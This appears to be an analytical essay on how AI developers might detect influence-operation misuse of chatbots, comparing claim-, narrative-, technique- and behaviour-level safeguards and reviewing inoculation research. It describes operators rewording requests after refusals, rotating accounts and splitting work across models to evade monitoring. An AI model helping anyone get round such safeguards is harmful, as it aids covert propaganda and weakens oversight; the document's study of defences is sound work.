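# Should AI misuse safeguards target recurring narratives rather than individual claims?

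## Claims, narratives, techniques and behaviour as targets for a safeguard

An influence operation is a coordinated effort, usually covert, to shift public opinion or political decisions. Governments, party activists and hired marketing firms all run them. Much of the work is writing posts, comments, news articles and biographies for invented reporters. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do that writing cheaply and in dozens of languages, so their developers build safeguards to prevent this use. A safeguard can target particular false claims, the narratives those claims support, manipulative ways of arguing, or accounts that hide who runs them. Each option lets some propaganda through and blocks some ordinary political speech, but the proportions differ.

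Three 2026 publications define influence operations without requiring their content to be false. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations by deception about who is acting and why. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) likewise stresses intent to deceive or covertly influence, typically with the origin, sponsorship or coordination concealed. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), a test of how readily language models write for state propaganda, counts only operations by one state against another, but includes openly state-run media. Under any of these definitions, an operation can use only true statements, and a private citizen who passes on a falsehood in good faith is not running one.

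### Four things to look for

In early February 2025, posts on Facebook and X falsely claimed that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought Hitler's "Eagle's Nest", a mountain retreat in Bavaria, for 14.2 million euros. Angueloff and Lehn investigated the claim in *No, Zelensky hasn't bought Eagle's Nest*, a fact-check for the news agency AFP. A video showed a purchase contract between Bavaria's state property company and a firm called San Tommaso S.R.L., but the property company said the contract was forged and Bavaria still owned the site. The Gnida Project, which researches Russian disinformation, attributed the story to a campaign known as Storm-1516.

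The purchase is a *claim*, one specific assertion that somebody can in principle check. Here a press release was enough to settle it.

A *narrative* is a recurring storyline that many different claims support, and it may itself be neither true nor false. Angueloff and Lehn name two common ones about Zelensky, that he is a Nazi and that he embezzles Western aid. The embezzlement narrative easily leads to a broader one, that supporting Ukraine is futile. Quelle and colleagues use that broader narrative and the Eagle's Nest rumour to show the range of what Russian campaigns spread. The rumour was plain disinformation, but the claim that support is futile is a prediction, which nobody can rate conclusively true or false.

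A *technique* is a way of manipulating people that does not depend on the topic, such as scapegoating or removing context. *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation* (Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022), a handbook from the University of Cambridge, Google's Jigsaw unit and BBC Media Action, adds personal attacks, appeals to fear or outrage, and the false dichotomy, which offers two options where more exist. The makers of the Eagle's Nest video used guilt by association with Hitler, and others could use the same technique against a politician in any country.

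*Behaviour* is what accounts do and who they pretend to be. One post linked to a website calling itself "Aktuelle Nachrichten in Deutschland" (Current News in Germany), which carried the story without a date or an author. AFP could not find the company or the Dresden address listed in its imprint. A behaviour-level safeguard would react to the sham news site and the accounts pushing its links, whatever the articles were about.

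Technique and behaviour overlap a little. Harjani and colleagues class impersonation as a technique, but it is more useful to call it behaviour when someone hides who runs an account or website, and technique when a text includes a made-up quotation, like the one the video attributed to the property company's management.

### Refusal, classifier, monitoring

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the three points at which developers can intervene. They differ mainly in how much material is available when the decision is made.

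In a refusal, the model declines to produce what a user asked for, based only on the request and whatever came earlier in the conversation. A request for a post announcing that Zelensky has bought the Eagle's Nest contains a checkable falsehood, which a model may recognise. But nothing in a request for 200 words on why support for Ukraine cannot succeed distinguishes an operator from a newspaper columnist. Refusals work best when the user states the aim openly. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Editing reports is an ordinary office task, so only their contents would reveal the misuse. Operators also reword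 requests after a refusal. Anthropic describes a firm selling election manipulation in Malaysia whose staff met refusals from Claude and then negotiated sanitised wording to keep building the same thing.

A classifier is a separate program that labels a request or a text, for instance as belonging to a narrative. Anthropic runs several at once on users' inputs and Claude's answers, each to detect one type of violation. When one of them flags something, the company can add instructions to steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. A classifier can be much more specialised than the model it guards, but it shares the columnist problem if it works on one text at a time.

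Monitoring means looking across many requests, posts or accounts for signs of a campaign. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give the example of an AI agent asked to click a button on a website. A single click looks the same whether the user is testing the site or defrauding advertisers with a click farm. In their method, a language model condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens (word fragments), so that hundreds of summaries fit into a single prompt. The model then summarises these together, usually for one user, and lists the interactions that a human reviewer should open. Reviewers judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to decide about harm. That figure comes from agents operating computers, though, and political writing may well be harder to summarise without losing important details.

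The same argument applies directly to influence operations. A meaningful share of the threat activity OpenAI encounters is requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text or creating a website. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives this as the reason for focusing on patterns of behaviour instead of isolated interactions.

Monitoring has its own gaps. One operator in Bangladesh, whom Anthropic banned for mass-producing invented news, had rotated through 29 Claude accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may also use different AI models at different stages of their work. Each developer then has only part of the evidence. An AI developer may catch an operation while the operators are still planning it and drafting the material, which a social media company seldom can. But once the posts are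 out, Anthropic has to rely on outside researchers and other companies to learn what happened to them.

### The arguments for and against narratives

The case for targeting narratives starts from how easily operators can vary a claim. Before the rumour about the Eagle's Nest, there was one that Zelenskyy had bought a villa near Berlin that once belonged to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, and it too came with a forged contract. Other versions involved two yachts and an 88-million-euro hotel in the French ski resort of Courchevel. The German broadcaster DW checked the hotel story, which one user passed on with a remark about "how your tax dollars are being spent" in a post that was shared 27,000 times. DW's *Fact check* (2024) dealt with Highgrove House, a mansion once owned by King Charles. EBU Spotlight's *Claim that President Zelenskyy bought a luxury casino resort is false*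 covers a casino in northern Cyprus and a post with 3.1 million views. The rumour about Hitler's Mercedes, which AFP listed among the older ones in early 2025, came up again a year later in Greece Fact Check's *Zelensky did NOT Buy Hitler's Limousine* (2026).

A safeguard with a list of known false claims would have needed a new entry each time, and each entry would have come after the rumour. Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024), a review of ten kinds of countermeasure, calls this a structural disadvantage, since people can make false claims more cheaply and spread them faster than others can correct them. Quelle and colleagues add that a well-funded operation could pick claims because they pass a filter, and that a model's resistance to one claim does not guarantee resistance to the next. The storyline, however, was the same for all the purchases. Harjani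 and colleagues make the same argument for prebunking, which means warning people about misleading content and refuting it before they meet it. They argue that refuting a narrative weakens many claims at once. They expect this to protect people more deeply on the topic than a lesson about techniques would, but to cover fewer topics. Their work concerns human readers, and whether software would benefit in the same way is a separate empirical question.

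The argument is stronger when an operation uses true claims. San Tommaso S.R.L. is a real company, and a 2022 entry in Ukraine's asset registry lists Zelensky's wife as its owner. In 2019 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reported that Zelensky had left a villa bought by the company out of his declaration of assets. An operator could leave out the Eagle's Nest, write only about the villa, and support the same storyline without writing a false sentence, and a safeguard that checks individual claims would not catch it.

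But narrative-level safeguards also have no good way to handle the case of the journalist who reported on the villa. The main objection to them is that sincere people hold the same views and use the same facts as influence operators. A member of parliament who votes against an aid package may believe that support for Ukraine is futile, and so may an economist who has studied the front line and the budgets. Both are entitled to say so and to use a chatbot to say it better. In the Russian case that OpenAI reported in August 2026, the operator of one account was producing German-language posts against the EU and for better relations with Russia, positions that many German citizens also hold.

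The boundaries of a narrative are also vague, and fact-checkers do not agree on what the word covers. Veridica's *WAR PROPAGANDA*, a Romanian site's entry on the Eagle's Nest, applies the label "narrative" to the claim of a single purchase. In *DiNaM*, a program for extracting narratives from fact-checks, Sosnowski, Modzelewski and colleagues (2025) adopt the definition of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, which requires a consistent set of contents that fact-checking can show to be false. That definition would protect the member of parliament, but it would also exclude the futility storyline wherever operators build it from forecasts and true reports, which is the case a narrative-level safeguard was supposed to cover. Under a looser definition, individual sentences become hard to classify. "Ukraine cannot retake Crimea by force"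 might count as part of the storyline, or as a military judgement that some of Ukraine's supporters share.

Somebody therefore has to draw the line, and drawing it is a political act. The Carnegie Endowment describes removing inauthentic accounts as more or less politically neutral, but warns that campaigns that compete with false ideas at the level of narrative and emotion can be hard to tell from political advocacy. That warning concerns counter-messaging, but a company that refuses to write for one side of an argument is even more open to accusations of bias. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, notes that AI companies are already accused of bias against conservatives, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals to discuss certain political topics as a fault when they measure their models' bias.

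Some operations have no recurring narrative to detect. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites, publishing in about 20 languages, to a French advertising agency whose political line changed from customer to customer. Its staff used Claude to rewrite the same source story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences. A narrative filter would at best have flagged one version and passed the other. Timing exposed the network, because its sites published nearly identical articles on the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

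It is hard to say how common such cases are. Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Operations in Social Networks*, sorted 80 foreign campaigns against elections and referendums between 2014 and 2024 by strategy, and found the release of a narrative in 97.5% of them. That category includes almost any original post that suits the operation's aim, so the figure is weaker support for watching narratives than it seems. The researchers also found what they call information pollution in 63.7% of the campaigns. This means flooding a platform with so much material that readers become disoriented, and it need not promote any particular narrative.

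Anthropic's written rules now focus more on behaviour. According to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*, the company replaced its blanket prohibitions on political content with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses. Its rules for AI agents forbid running multiple accounts to evade detection and automating influence operations, but do not mention what the accounts may argue. OpenAI also restricts political use by volume. Bernard reports that it bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, which applies to honest campaigners as well as covert ones.

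### New claims, new narratives, new operations

Operators constantly produce new material, so a safeguard that works only on the examples its builders had is of little use. Material can be new in several ways, and a safeguard's success with one kind of novelty is weak evidence that it will handle the others.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on the rumours about the Goebbels villa, the yachts and the Mercedes. If it then flags the rumour about the Eagle's Nest, it has generalised to a new claim within a known narrative. Narrative-level safeguards exist to catch this kind of novelty, and it is the easiest kind to catch, because the new rumour shares a protagonist, a plot and often a forged contract with the old ones.

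Generalising to a new narrative is harder. Before Moldova's 2025 election, an editor working for Russian state media used Claude to spread fabricated claims about the country's president, Maia Sandu. A classifier trained on rumours about Zelensky's shopping would have no basis for detecting those claims unless it had also learned something about technique.

A familiar storyline may also appear in a new language or come from a new operation. The Eagle's Nest rumour circulated in Bulgarian, Czech, French, German and Polish as well as English. Quelle and colleagues test models only in English and expect their results to understate the problem in other languages. A different team of operators will have its own habits of phrasing and posting, and Pastor-Galindo and colleagues note that detectors trained on labelled examples do not yet fully handle variation over time and between campaigns.

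Whether a new claim counts as a new narrative depends on how the narratives are defined. The claim that Zelensky bought Highgrove House is a new narrative for a classifier trained on "Zelensky is a Nazi", but a familiar one for a classifier trained on "Zelensky spends your money on luxury". A developer who defines the categories broadly enough can report almost any success as generalisation within a known narrative, but the classifier will also flag more ordinary criticism of Zelensky.

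### Why rare targets make for many false alarms

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported just over 40 networks in total, including those involved in scams and hacking. Even if it missed many more, the people running them are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT users, and any filter's performance depends on how rare they are.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000,000 requests to a chatbot come from an influence operation. A filter that looks for listed false claims flags 20% of the operation's requests and 0.01% of the legitimate ones. A filter that looks for narratives flags 80% of the operation's requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. A *hit* is a flagged request from the operation, a *false alarm* is a flagged legitimate request, and *precision* is the share of flagged requests that are hits.

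| Invented example | Claim filter | Narrative filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 100 | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms, out of 999,900 | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 20 / 120 = 17% | 80 / 10,080 = 0.8% |

The narrative filter finds four times as much of the operation as the claim filter, but more than 99 of every 100 requests it flags are innocent. Each of the 60 additional hits comes with about 165 additional false alarms. To match the claim filter's precision while keeping its own 80 hits, the narrative filter would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1% to 0.04%.

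A rate of 1% also sounds milder than it is, because the false alarms would not be spread evenly. Requests for recipes or spreadsheets don't resemble a narrative about Ukraine, so the filter would not flag them. If 20,000 of the million requests concerned the war and all the false alarms were among them, the filter would flag half of legitimate users' requests about it. Over-blocking (the refusal, flagging or removal of legitimate content) would affect political speech almost exclusively.

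The consequence of a flag matters just as much. Ten thousand wrongful refusals are a serious harm, but the same number of entries in a monitoring log may be tolerable if nobody acts on a single entry alone. Say the operation's 100 requests come from five accounts with 20 each. The narrative filter would flag about 16 requests per account, compared with an average of 0.2 for an ordinary account with the same amount of traffic, so the five would stand out. A campaigner against military aid who uses the chatbot every day would also stand out, as would a researcher who studies Russian propaganda. Counting flags per account removes accidental false alarms but not systematic ones, so an investigator still needs evidence of behaviour to tell these people from the operators.

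A filter can also raise its hit count by flagging more of everything, without getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Psychologists meet the same problem when they test whether a warning helps people against misinformation. Suppose readers call 60% of misleading posts manipulative before a warning and 80% after it. If they call 20% of sound posts manipulative both times, the warning has improved their *discernment*, the ability to tell misleading content from sound content. If that 20% instead rises to 40%, the gap between the two rates is still 40 percentage points, and the warning has only produced *response bias*, a general tendency to call things manipulative. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes if they show participants only misleading posts. Quelle and colleagues guard against the problem in language models by also asking for posts about harmless political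 facts, since a model that declines everything political would otherwise look safe.

Developers have also begun to test safeguards on both harmful and legitimate requests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 300 harmful election requests and all 300 legitimate ones. That rules out crude over-blocking, but the sample is too small to reliably detect rare errors. A model that wrongly refused 0.1% of legitimate requests would have about a three in four chance of making no mistakes on 300 of them, but would wrongly refuse roughly 1,000 in a million.

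## The Bad News game: does learning techniques protect against untaught misinformation?

Psychologists have studied how people respond to misinformation they haven't seen before, and much of this work builds on inoculation theory, which William McGuire proposed in the early 1960s. According to the theory, a weakened version of a misleading argument prepares people to resist the full version, much as a vaccine containing a weakened virus prepares the body for the real one. Like all prebunking, an inoculation combines a warning with a refutation given in advance. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* (van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Compton, 2020) describes a study in which researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about climate change, then gave them facts and arguments against misinformation they had yet to see. The participants were partly resistant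 to that misinformation afterwards.

Issue-based inoculation prepares people for a particular claim or narrative, so someone has to know in advance which one is coming. Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognise techniques such as conspiratorial reasoning. Its advocates expect it to transfer better to new claims because the techniques of misinformation stay largely the same while the content changes constantly. If they are right, a reader who has learned to spot a conspiracy theory about vaccines should also be harder to fool with one about an election.

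This promise covers two kinds of transfer. A reader may recognise a familiar technique in a new story, or may resist misleading content that uses none of the techniques the prebunk taught. The second kind, called *cross-protection*, is much more ambitious. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) looked for both in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*.

### What players learned and how they rated posts

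The researchers used *Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. The player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing all credibility. Over about 15 minutes, the game teaches six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, polarising groups, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling (baiting others into outrage). Players practise each one on mock social media posts. The idea behind this "active" form of inoculation is that people remember counterarguments better if they work them out themselves.

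Between March and September 2020, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran a survey inside the game in which players rated posts before and after playing. No control group rated the posts twice without playing in between. The participants were also self-selected, since they had all found the game, agreed to the survey and completed it. About half were aged 18 to 29, more than half had a higher degree, and on average they leaned left.

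In the first experiment, 1,216 players rated the reliability of the same nine posts twice, on a scale from 1 to 7. Six were real examples of misinformation, one for each technique, including "Exposing the shadow 'elite' controlling the world". A seventh was a false post about the coronavirus, and the other two were real news from Reuters and the Associated Press.

The average rating of the seven misleading posts fell from 2.58 to 2.22, a Cohen's d of 0.37. Here, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the players' individual changes, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Ratings fell for all six posts that used taught techniques. The coronavirus post's rating fell by only 0.06 standard deviations, but players had trusted it so little at the start that its rating could hardly fall further.

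Ratings of real news fell too, from 5.35 to 5.18 (d = 0.10). This figure is uncertain because it covers only two posts, and only the rating of the one about Brexit dropped significantly. The gap between average ratings for real and misleading posts still widened slightly, from 2.78 to 2.96, which Roozenbeek and colleagues took as evidence of better discernment.

They also found that the game had the largest effect on players who had trusted the misinformation most beforehand. This is hard to interpret without a control group, because people who give unusually high ratings the first time tend to give lower ones the second time, whatever they do in between.

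### False headlines without the taught techniques

Experiment 2 tested cross-protection. Roozenbeek and colleagues collected 972 responses and analysed 968. Players rated the accuracy of headlines from earlier misinformation research, and the false ones did not explicitly use the six techniques. Two sets of headlines, A and B, each had four true and four false headlines. Each player rated one set, chosen at random, before the game and the other afterwards, so nobody rated the same headline twice.

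| Average accuracy rating, 1 to 7 | False, before | False, after | True, before | True, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players who saw set A, then B | 2.67 | 2.41 | 4.77 | 4.50 |
| Players who saw set B, then A | 2.36 | 2.41 | 4.36 | 4.68 |
| All players | 2.52 | 2.41 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

Across all players, ratings of false headlines fell by about a tenth of a point (d = 0.10), while ratings of true headlines stayed about the same (d = 0.01). Discernment, the gap between the two, improved by d = 0.08. On average, the game did not make players more suspicious of true headlines in this experiment, although it had seemed to in experiment 1.

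But players who started with set A became equally more doubtful about true and false headlines, while those who started with set B trusted true headlines more after the game and false ones about the same. Most of this difference probably comes from the headlines themselves, because set A was more believable throughout. A fairer comparison is between players who rated a set before the game and others who rated the same set afterwards. Ratings of the false headlines in set A fell from 2.66 to 2.41 (d = 0.20). Ratings of those in set B did not fall, so the evidence for cross-protection comes only from the four false headlines in set A.

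The two experiments don't show that about a quarter of the protection survives when the technique is missing, even though 0.10 is roughly a quarter of 0.37. Experiment 2 also used headlines instead of posts, asked about accuracy instead of reliability, and showed new items after the game. Any of these changes could have affected the size of the effect. Experiment 2 also didn't test whether learning about one technique protects against a quite different one. Roozenbeek and colleagues leave that question to future research, and a later trial of election videos in 12 EU countries examined it.

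### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) argue in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that a wider gap between average ratings does not necessarily mean better discernment. They separate how true a headline seems to someone from how that person turns the impression into a number. For example, Higham began his career in Canada, where an average essay earned about 70%. When he moved to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark, he had to adopt a stricter standard and mark the same essays lower, though his opinion of them had not changed.

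A change of standard can also alter the gap between the average ratings of true and fake news. Higham and colleagues modelled raters who were all equally good at telling the two apart. The gap was about 1.0 when raters spread their ratings over the whole seven-point scale and 2.2 when they mostly gave 1s and 7s. A researcher comparing these gaps would think the second group was more than twice as discerning as the first.

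They recommend the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a rater places a random true item above a random false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so someone who marks everything more strictly will score about the same as before.

Higham and colleagues recalculated the results of experiment 1 this way. The players' average AUC was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it (d = 0.02), a difference well within chance. An index of response bias, running from −1 (calling everything true) to +1 (calling everything false), rose from 0.11 to 0.25 (d = 0.37). They interpreted these results to mean that players had become more inclined to call items false without getting better at telling true from false. They also found that some averages in the supplement to the 2022 paper were wrong. Roozenbeek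 and colleagues published a correction and maintained that their main conclusions were unaffected.

The results of Experiment 2 are slightly more favorable to the game. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham report a small gain in discrimination (d = 0.13) and a stricter standard (d = 0.19) for set A, with no significant change in either for set B. The headline result is therefore stronger for taught techniques, but there is less evidence that it reflects discernment.

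### Three reanalyses, two answers

The dispute began with a wider reanalysis. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) searched for game studies that had collected ratings of both true and false news and whose raw data they could get. Five of 41 candidate papers qualified, four on *Bad News* and one on *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID-19. One of the five papers left out the ratings of true news that its study had collected.

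They concluded that when the true and false items were comparable, the games led players to call more of everything false and did not improve discrimination. In the largest study, with 13,564 players in the reanalysis, AUC did rise, from 0.88 to 0.91, but the items were not comparable. The true ones included the news that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border. Players rated the true items 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game, and added suspicion was unlikely to make them doubt such familiar news. The researchers had invented the false items, which left more room for doubt. General suspicion could therefore have raised AUC even if players got no better at telling true from false.

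Still, the results in their table are compatible with either a small real improvement or none. In all eight comparisons involving one of the games, average AUC stayed the same or rose after playing, by up to 0.03. In the five control comparisons, the changes ranged from −0.01 to +0.02. Several of the game groups had fewer than 100 people, too few to detect such small gains reliably.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled far more data in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which covers 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Their hierarchical model estimates an overall effect while allowing it to vary between experiments, so small gains that are inconclusive individually can together provide evidence of an effect. They found that inoculation improved discrimination without increasing response bias, and they report this for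 both games and videos.

Van der Linden, who co-wrote the 2022 experiments, is one of the authors, and all the data came from his extended research group. The psychologist Tom Stafford sees this as the main reason for doubt. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, he praises the open data and preregistration but notes that studies from one group may share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically clear signs of being false. If they do, all thirty-three studies would be no more convincing than one. He contrasts them with a 2024 independent experiment by Hoes and colleagues, which found more scepticism but no better discrimination. The critics are also a small group, and Higham and Modirrousta-Galian were involved in all three critical papers discussed here.

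A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, supports the critics. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several kinds of intervention in one model even if no single experiment tested them all. Across 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but no better at telling true from false. Only paying people for correct answers improved that ability.

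The total of 30,530 overstates how much evidence the preprint provides about inoculation. According to the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions*, the main model had 19,260 participants, of whom only 729 had received inoculation. The extended model had 2,711 inoculated participants, plus 1,466 who also received feedback. The researchers also reduced rating scales to two categories. On scales with an odd number of points, they treated the midpoint as missing. They excluded participants with missing values, and overall they lost 28% of participants. The midpoint rule removes people who were unsure, and it probably excluded many participants in *Bad News* studies, which usually use seven-point scales.

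The estimates for discernment contradict each other less than the conclusions do. The preprint estimates the effect of inoculation at 0.002 (95% interval −0.127 to 0.144), measured as the change in the distance a rater perceives between true and false items, in standard deviations. Under the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, an increase in AUC from 0.75 to 0.77 corresponds to about 0.09, which lies inside that interval. The preprint's data are therefore also compatible with a small gain of the kind Simchon and colleagues could detect.

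The findings on response bias are harder to reconcile. The preprint finds a shift of 0.104 towards stricter judging, but the interval starts at 0.008, barely above zero. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham find a much clearer shift in several of the game studies, including one in which the control group played *Tetris* and hardly changed. Simchon and colleagues find no shift on average. Differences in study selection and in the statistical model could explain the disagreement, but nobody has shown which does.

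Older meta-analyses can't settle this question. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) covered 42 studies with 42,530 participants, but only 12 of them reported how well people told credible from misleading content.

New experiments could answer this question if they used many more headlines and a better control group. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest giving controls a game with the same material but without the training. Their own study shows how unstable results from a few headlines can be. An earlier experiment in India had found a gain in discrimination of d = 0.45, by far the largest they tabulate apart from those for *Go Viral!*, but all its participants had seen one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants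 and swapped the sets for half of them. Discrimination did not improve, even among those who saw the headlines in the original order. Their sample was large enough to detect a moderate effect, but not a very small one.

Inoculation does not inevitably cause general suspicion. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports an exploratory analysis of true and false statements on both sides of the climate debate. One of the inoculations made participants slightly better at judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action (δ = 0.11, on a scale similar to d), while their judgements of true statements in favour of delay stayed practically the same. A narrative-level safeguard would also need to act on false claims without affecting true ones on the same side.

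My best reading of the dispute is that the game slightly improves players' discernment for content that uses the techniques it teaches, and that in at least some of the studies it also makes them somewhat more suspicious. None of the pooled results establishes that the game protects against misinformation that uses other techniques, because the false items in the game studies were mostly written to display the taught ones.

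### From players to classifiers

Nearly the same lesson about measurement applies to software. A classifier typically gives each text a score and flags everything above a threshold. AUC measures how well the scores separate propaganda from legitimate text, and the threshold determines how much of each gets flagged. Higham and colleagues' finding in experiment 1 would correspond to lowering the threshold on the same classifier. A developer can at least see the threshold, reverse the change and measure its effects on thousands of texts.

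Developers can also repeat the border wall mistake by testing a classifier on legitimate requests that are too easy to judge. A classifier that allows every request about the date of an election may still block many sincere arguments against military aid. The legitimate test material has to be about as hard to judge as the propaganda to reveal over-blocking.

The game's effect sizes, such as the d of 0.10 for false headlines, do not estimate how well a classifier would handle an unfamiliar narrative, because people and classifiers learn differently. A player gets six explicit rules and a few examples, and already knows a lot about politics and news. Inoculation theory also assumes that the forewarning motivates people to defend themselves, and a classifier has no such motivation. A classifier usually learns from many labelled examples and may pick up any feature that separates them. If most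 of the propaganda in its training data mentions Zelensky, it may learn to detect his name instead of the technique.

Training with examples and feedback is a closer human parallel. Seabrooke and colleagues think the game's explicit rules may be part of its problem, since people can tell true from fake headlines better than chance while believing they are guessing. They suggest showing people many examples of both kinds and telling them after each answer whether they were right. In another of their studies, this markedly improved people's ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones. The evidence is weaker for fake news. When Leder and colleagues added feedback exercises to *Bad News* in 2024, discrimination improved by only d = 0.06. Giving a language model written descriptions of misinformation strategies is closer to what the game does, and researchers have tested that separately.

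Rules about techniques can also catch legitimate writing, whether people or software apply them. Seabrooke and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hart and colleagues that found highly polarised coverage in reputable newspapers. Politicians attack their opponents and appeal to emotion in open campaigns. A safeguard that reacted to these features alone would block a lot of ordinary political writing, even if it recognised them perfectly in texts on new subjects.

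Mistakes by a reader and by a classifier also have different consequences. Roozenbeek and colleagues are not alarmed by the lower trust in real news, because the drop was small and players still rated real news as fairly reliable. They add that it can be healthy to check several sources before believing a headline. This defence is reasonable for readers, who can check a second newspaper and reconsider. But a user whose request is refused gets no text, and a classifier repeats the mistake for everyone who makes a similar request.

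Even among readers, Seabrooke and colleagues are more worried about suspicion, because most people see far more true news than false, and a general increase in doubt would mostly affect true news. Influence operations are probably even rarer among chatbot requests, so a similar increase in suspicion would do more harm there. A reader who falls for one post may share it with some friends, but an operator who gets one text past a filter can publish it from hundreds of accounts. Operators also adapt to refusals, whereas the headlines in these experiments never changed in response to what the players had learned.

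## Election videos in 12 EU countries: transfer from one manipulation tactic to another

The game studies left open whether a lesson about one technique protects people against a quite different one. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, with 19,735 people aged 45 and over. They ran 13 surveys in September and October 2024, about three months after the EU elections, with one in each country except Belgium, which had one in French and one in Flemish. Each participant watched one short video, assigned at random. Three of the videos each taught one manipulation tactic: scapegoating, decontextualisation (removing information from its context) or discrediting (attacking a person to undermine what they say). The control group watched highlights from Lionel Messi's football career. Everyone then judged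 items covering all three tactics, so the trial can show how a lesson on one tactic affected judgements of the other two.

Moonshot, an organisation that works against online harms, produced the videos with Google and its Jigsaw unit and ran them as advertisements around the elections. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* explains that the campaign taught viewers about manipulation tactics instead of refuting narratives, partly to avoid ruling on sensitive political questions. Several of the trial's authors work for Moonshot or Jigsaw, so the trial is partly the makers' evaluation of their own videos.

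### Pairs of headlines

The researchers wrote 24 pairs of items, eight for each tactic. Both items in a pair covered the same topic, but only one was manipulative. A scapegoating headline blamed failing local businesses on teenagers' online shopping addiction, and its counterpart gave the share of Americans with a shopping addiction. A decontextualised item showed a peaceful photo under a headline about a violent protest. A discrediting item told readers to distrust an economist on inflation because the economist had been fined for reckless driving, while its counterpart read "Economists explain how recessions occur". The researchers randomly assigned which version of a pair each participant saw.

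Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how manipulative each item was and how willing they would be to share it. They also answered a multiple-choice question about which manipulation tactic, if any, the item used. The options were the tactic that the pair was about, two decoys such as "Appeal to conflict", and "None of the above", which was the correct answer for non-manipulative items.

The non-manipulative items were bland, and none was a sincere but heated political argument. Even so, the control group correctly identified only 48% of them in the scapegoating pairs and 43% in the decontextualisation pairs. The items had not been piloted, and people evidently found many of them ambiguous.

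### The tactic each video taught

The 50-second videos slightly improved discernment on the rating scale, again measured as a gap between average ratings. The gap grew by d = 0.08 for scapegoating, 0.10 for decontextualisation and 0.12 for discrediting. Ratings of manipulative items rose, while those of innocent items hardly changed. After the scapegoating video, for instance, manipulative items averaged 4.69 and innocent items 3.88, compared with 4.50 and 3.85 in the control group. The researchers also tested 20-second versions, but only in France, Germany and Italy, and only the discrediting video improved discernment significantly (d = 0.09).

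The results for naming the technique look much better, with d = 0.38 for scapegoating, 0.35 for decontextualisation and 0.20 for discrediting. But the score behind these figures does not measure discernment, because it rises with every false alarm. Biddlestone and colleagues describe taking the share of manipulative items that a person named correctly and subtracting the share of innocent items that the person cleared correctly. A perfect participant would therefore score 100 − 100 = 0, while someone who picked the pair's tactic every time, without reading the headline, would score 100 − 0 = 100.

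False alarms increased. People who had watched the long scapegoating video named the tactic in 58% of manipulative scapegoating items, up from 45% in the control group, but recognised only 41% of the innocent items as innocent, down from 48%. Subtracting the second percentage from the first in each group produces a gain of 20 percentage points. Overall accuracy, which counts both kinds of right answer, rose only from 47% to 49%. It rose from 37% to 39% for decontextualisation and from 49% to 50% for discrediting. Those gains correspond to a d of roughly 0.04 to 0.09. In their discussion, the researchers put the average effect on technique discernment at d = 0.08, which matches the gains in overall accuracy, not the much larger figures in their results.

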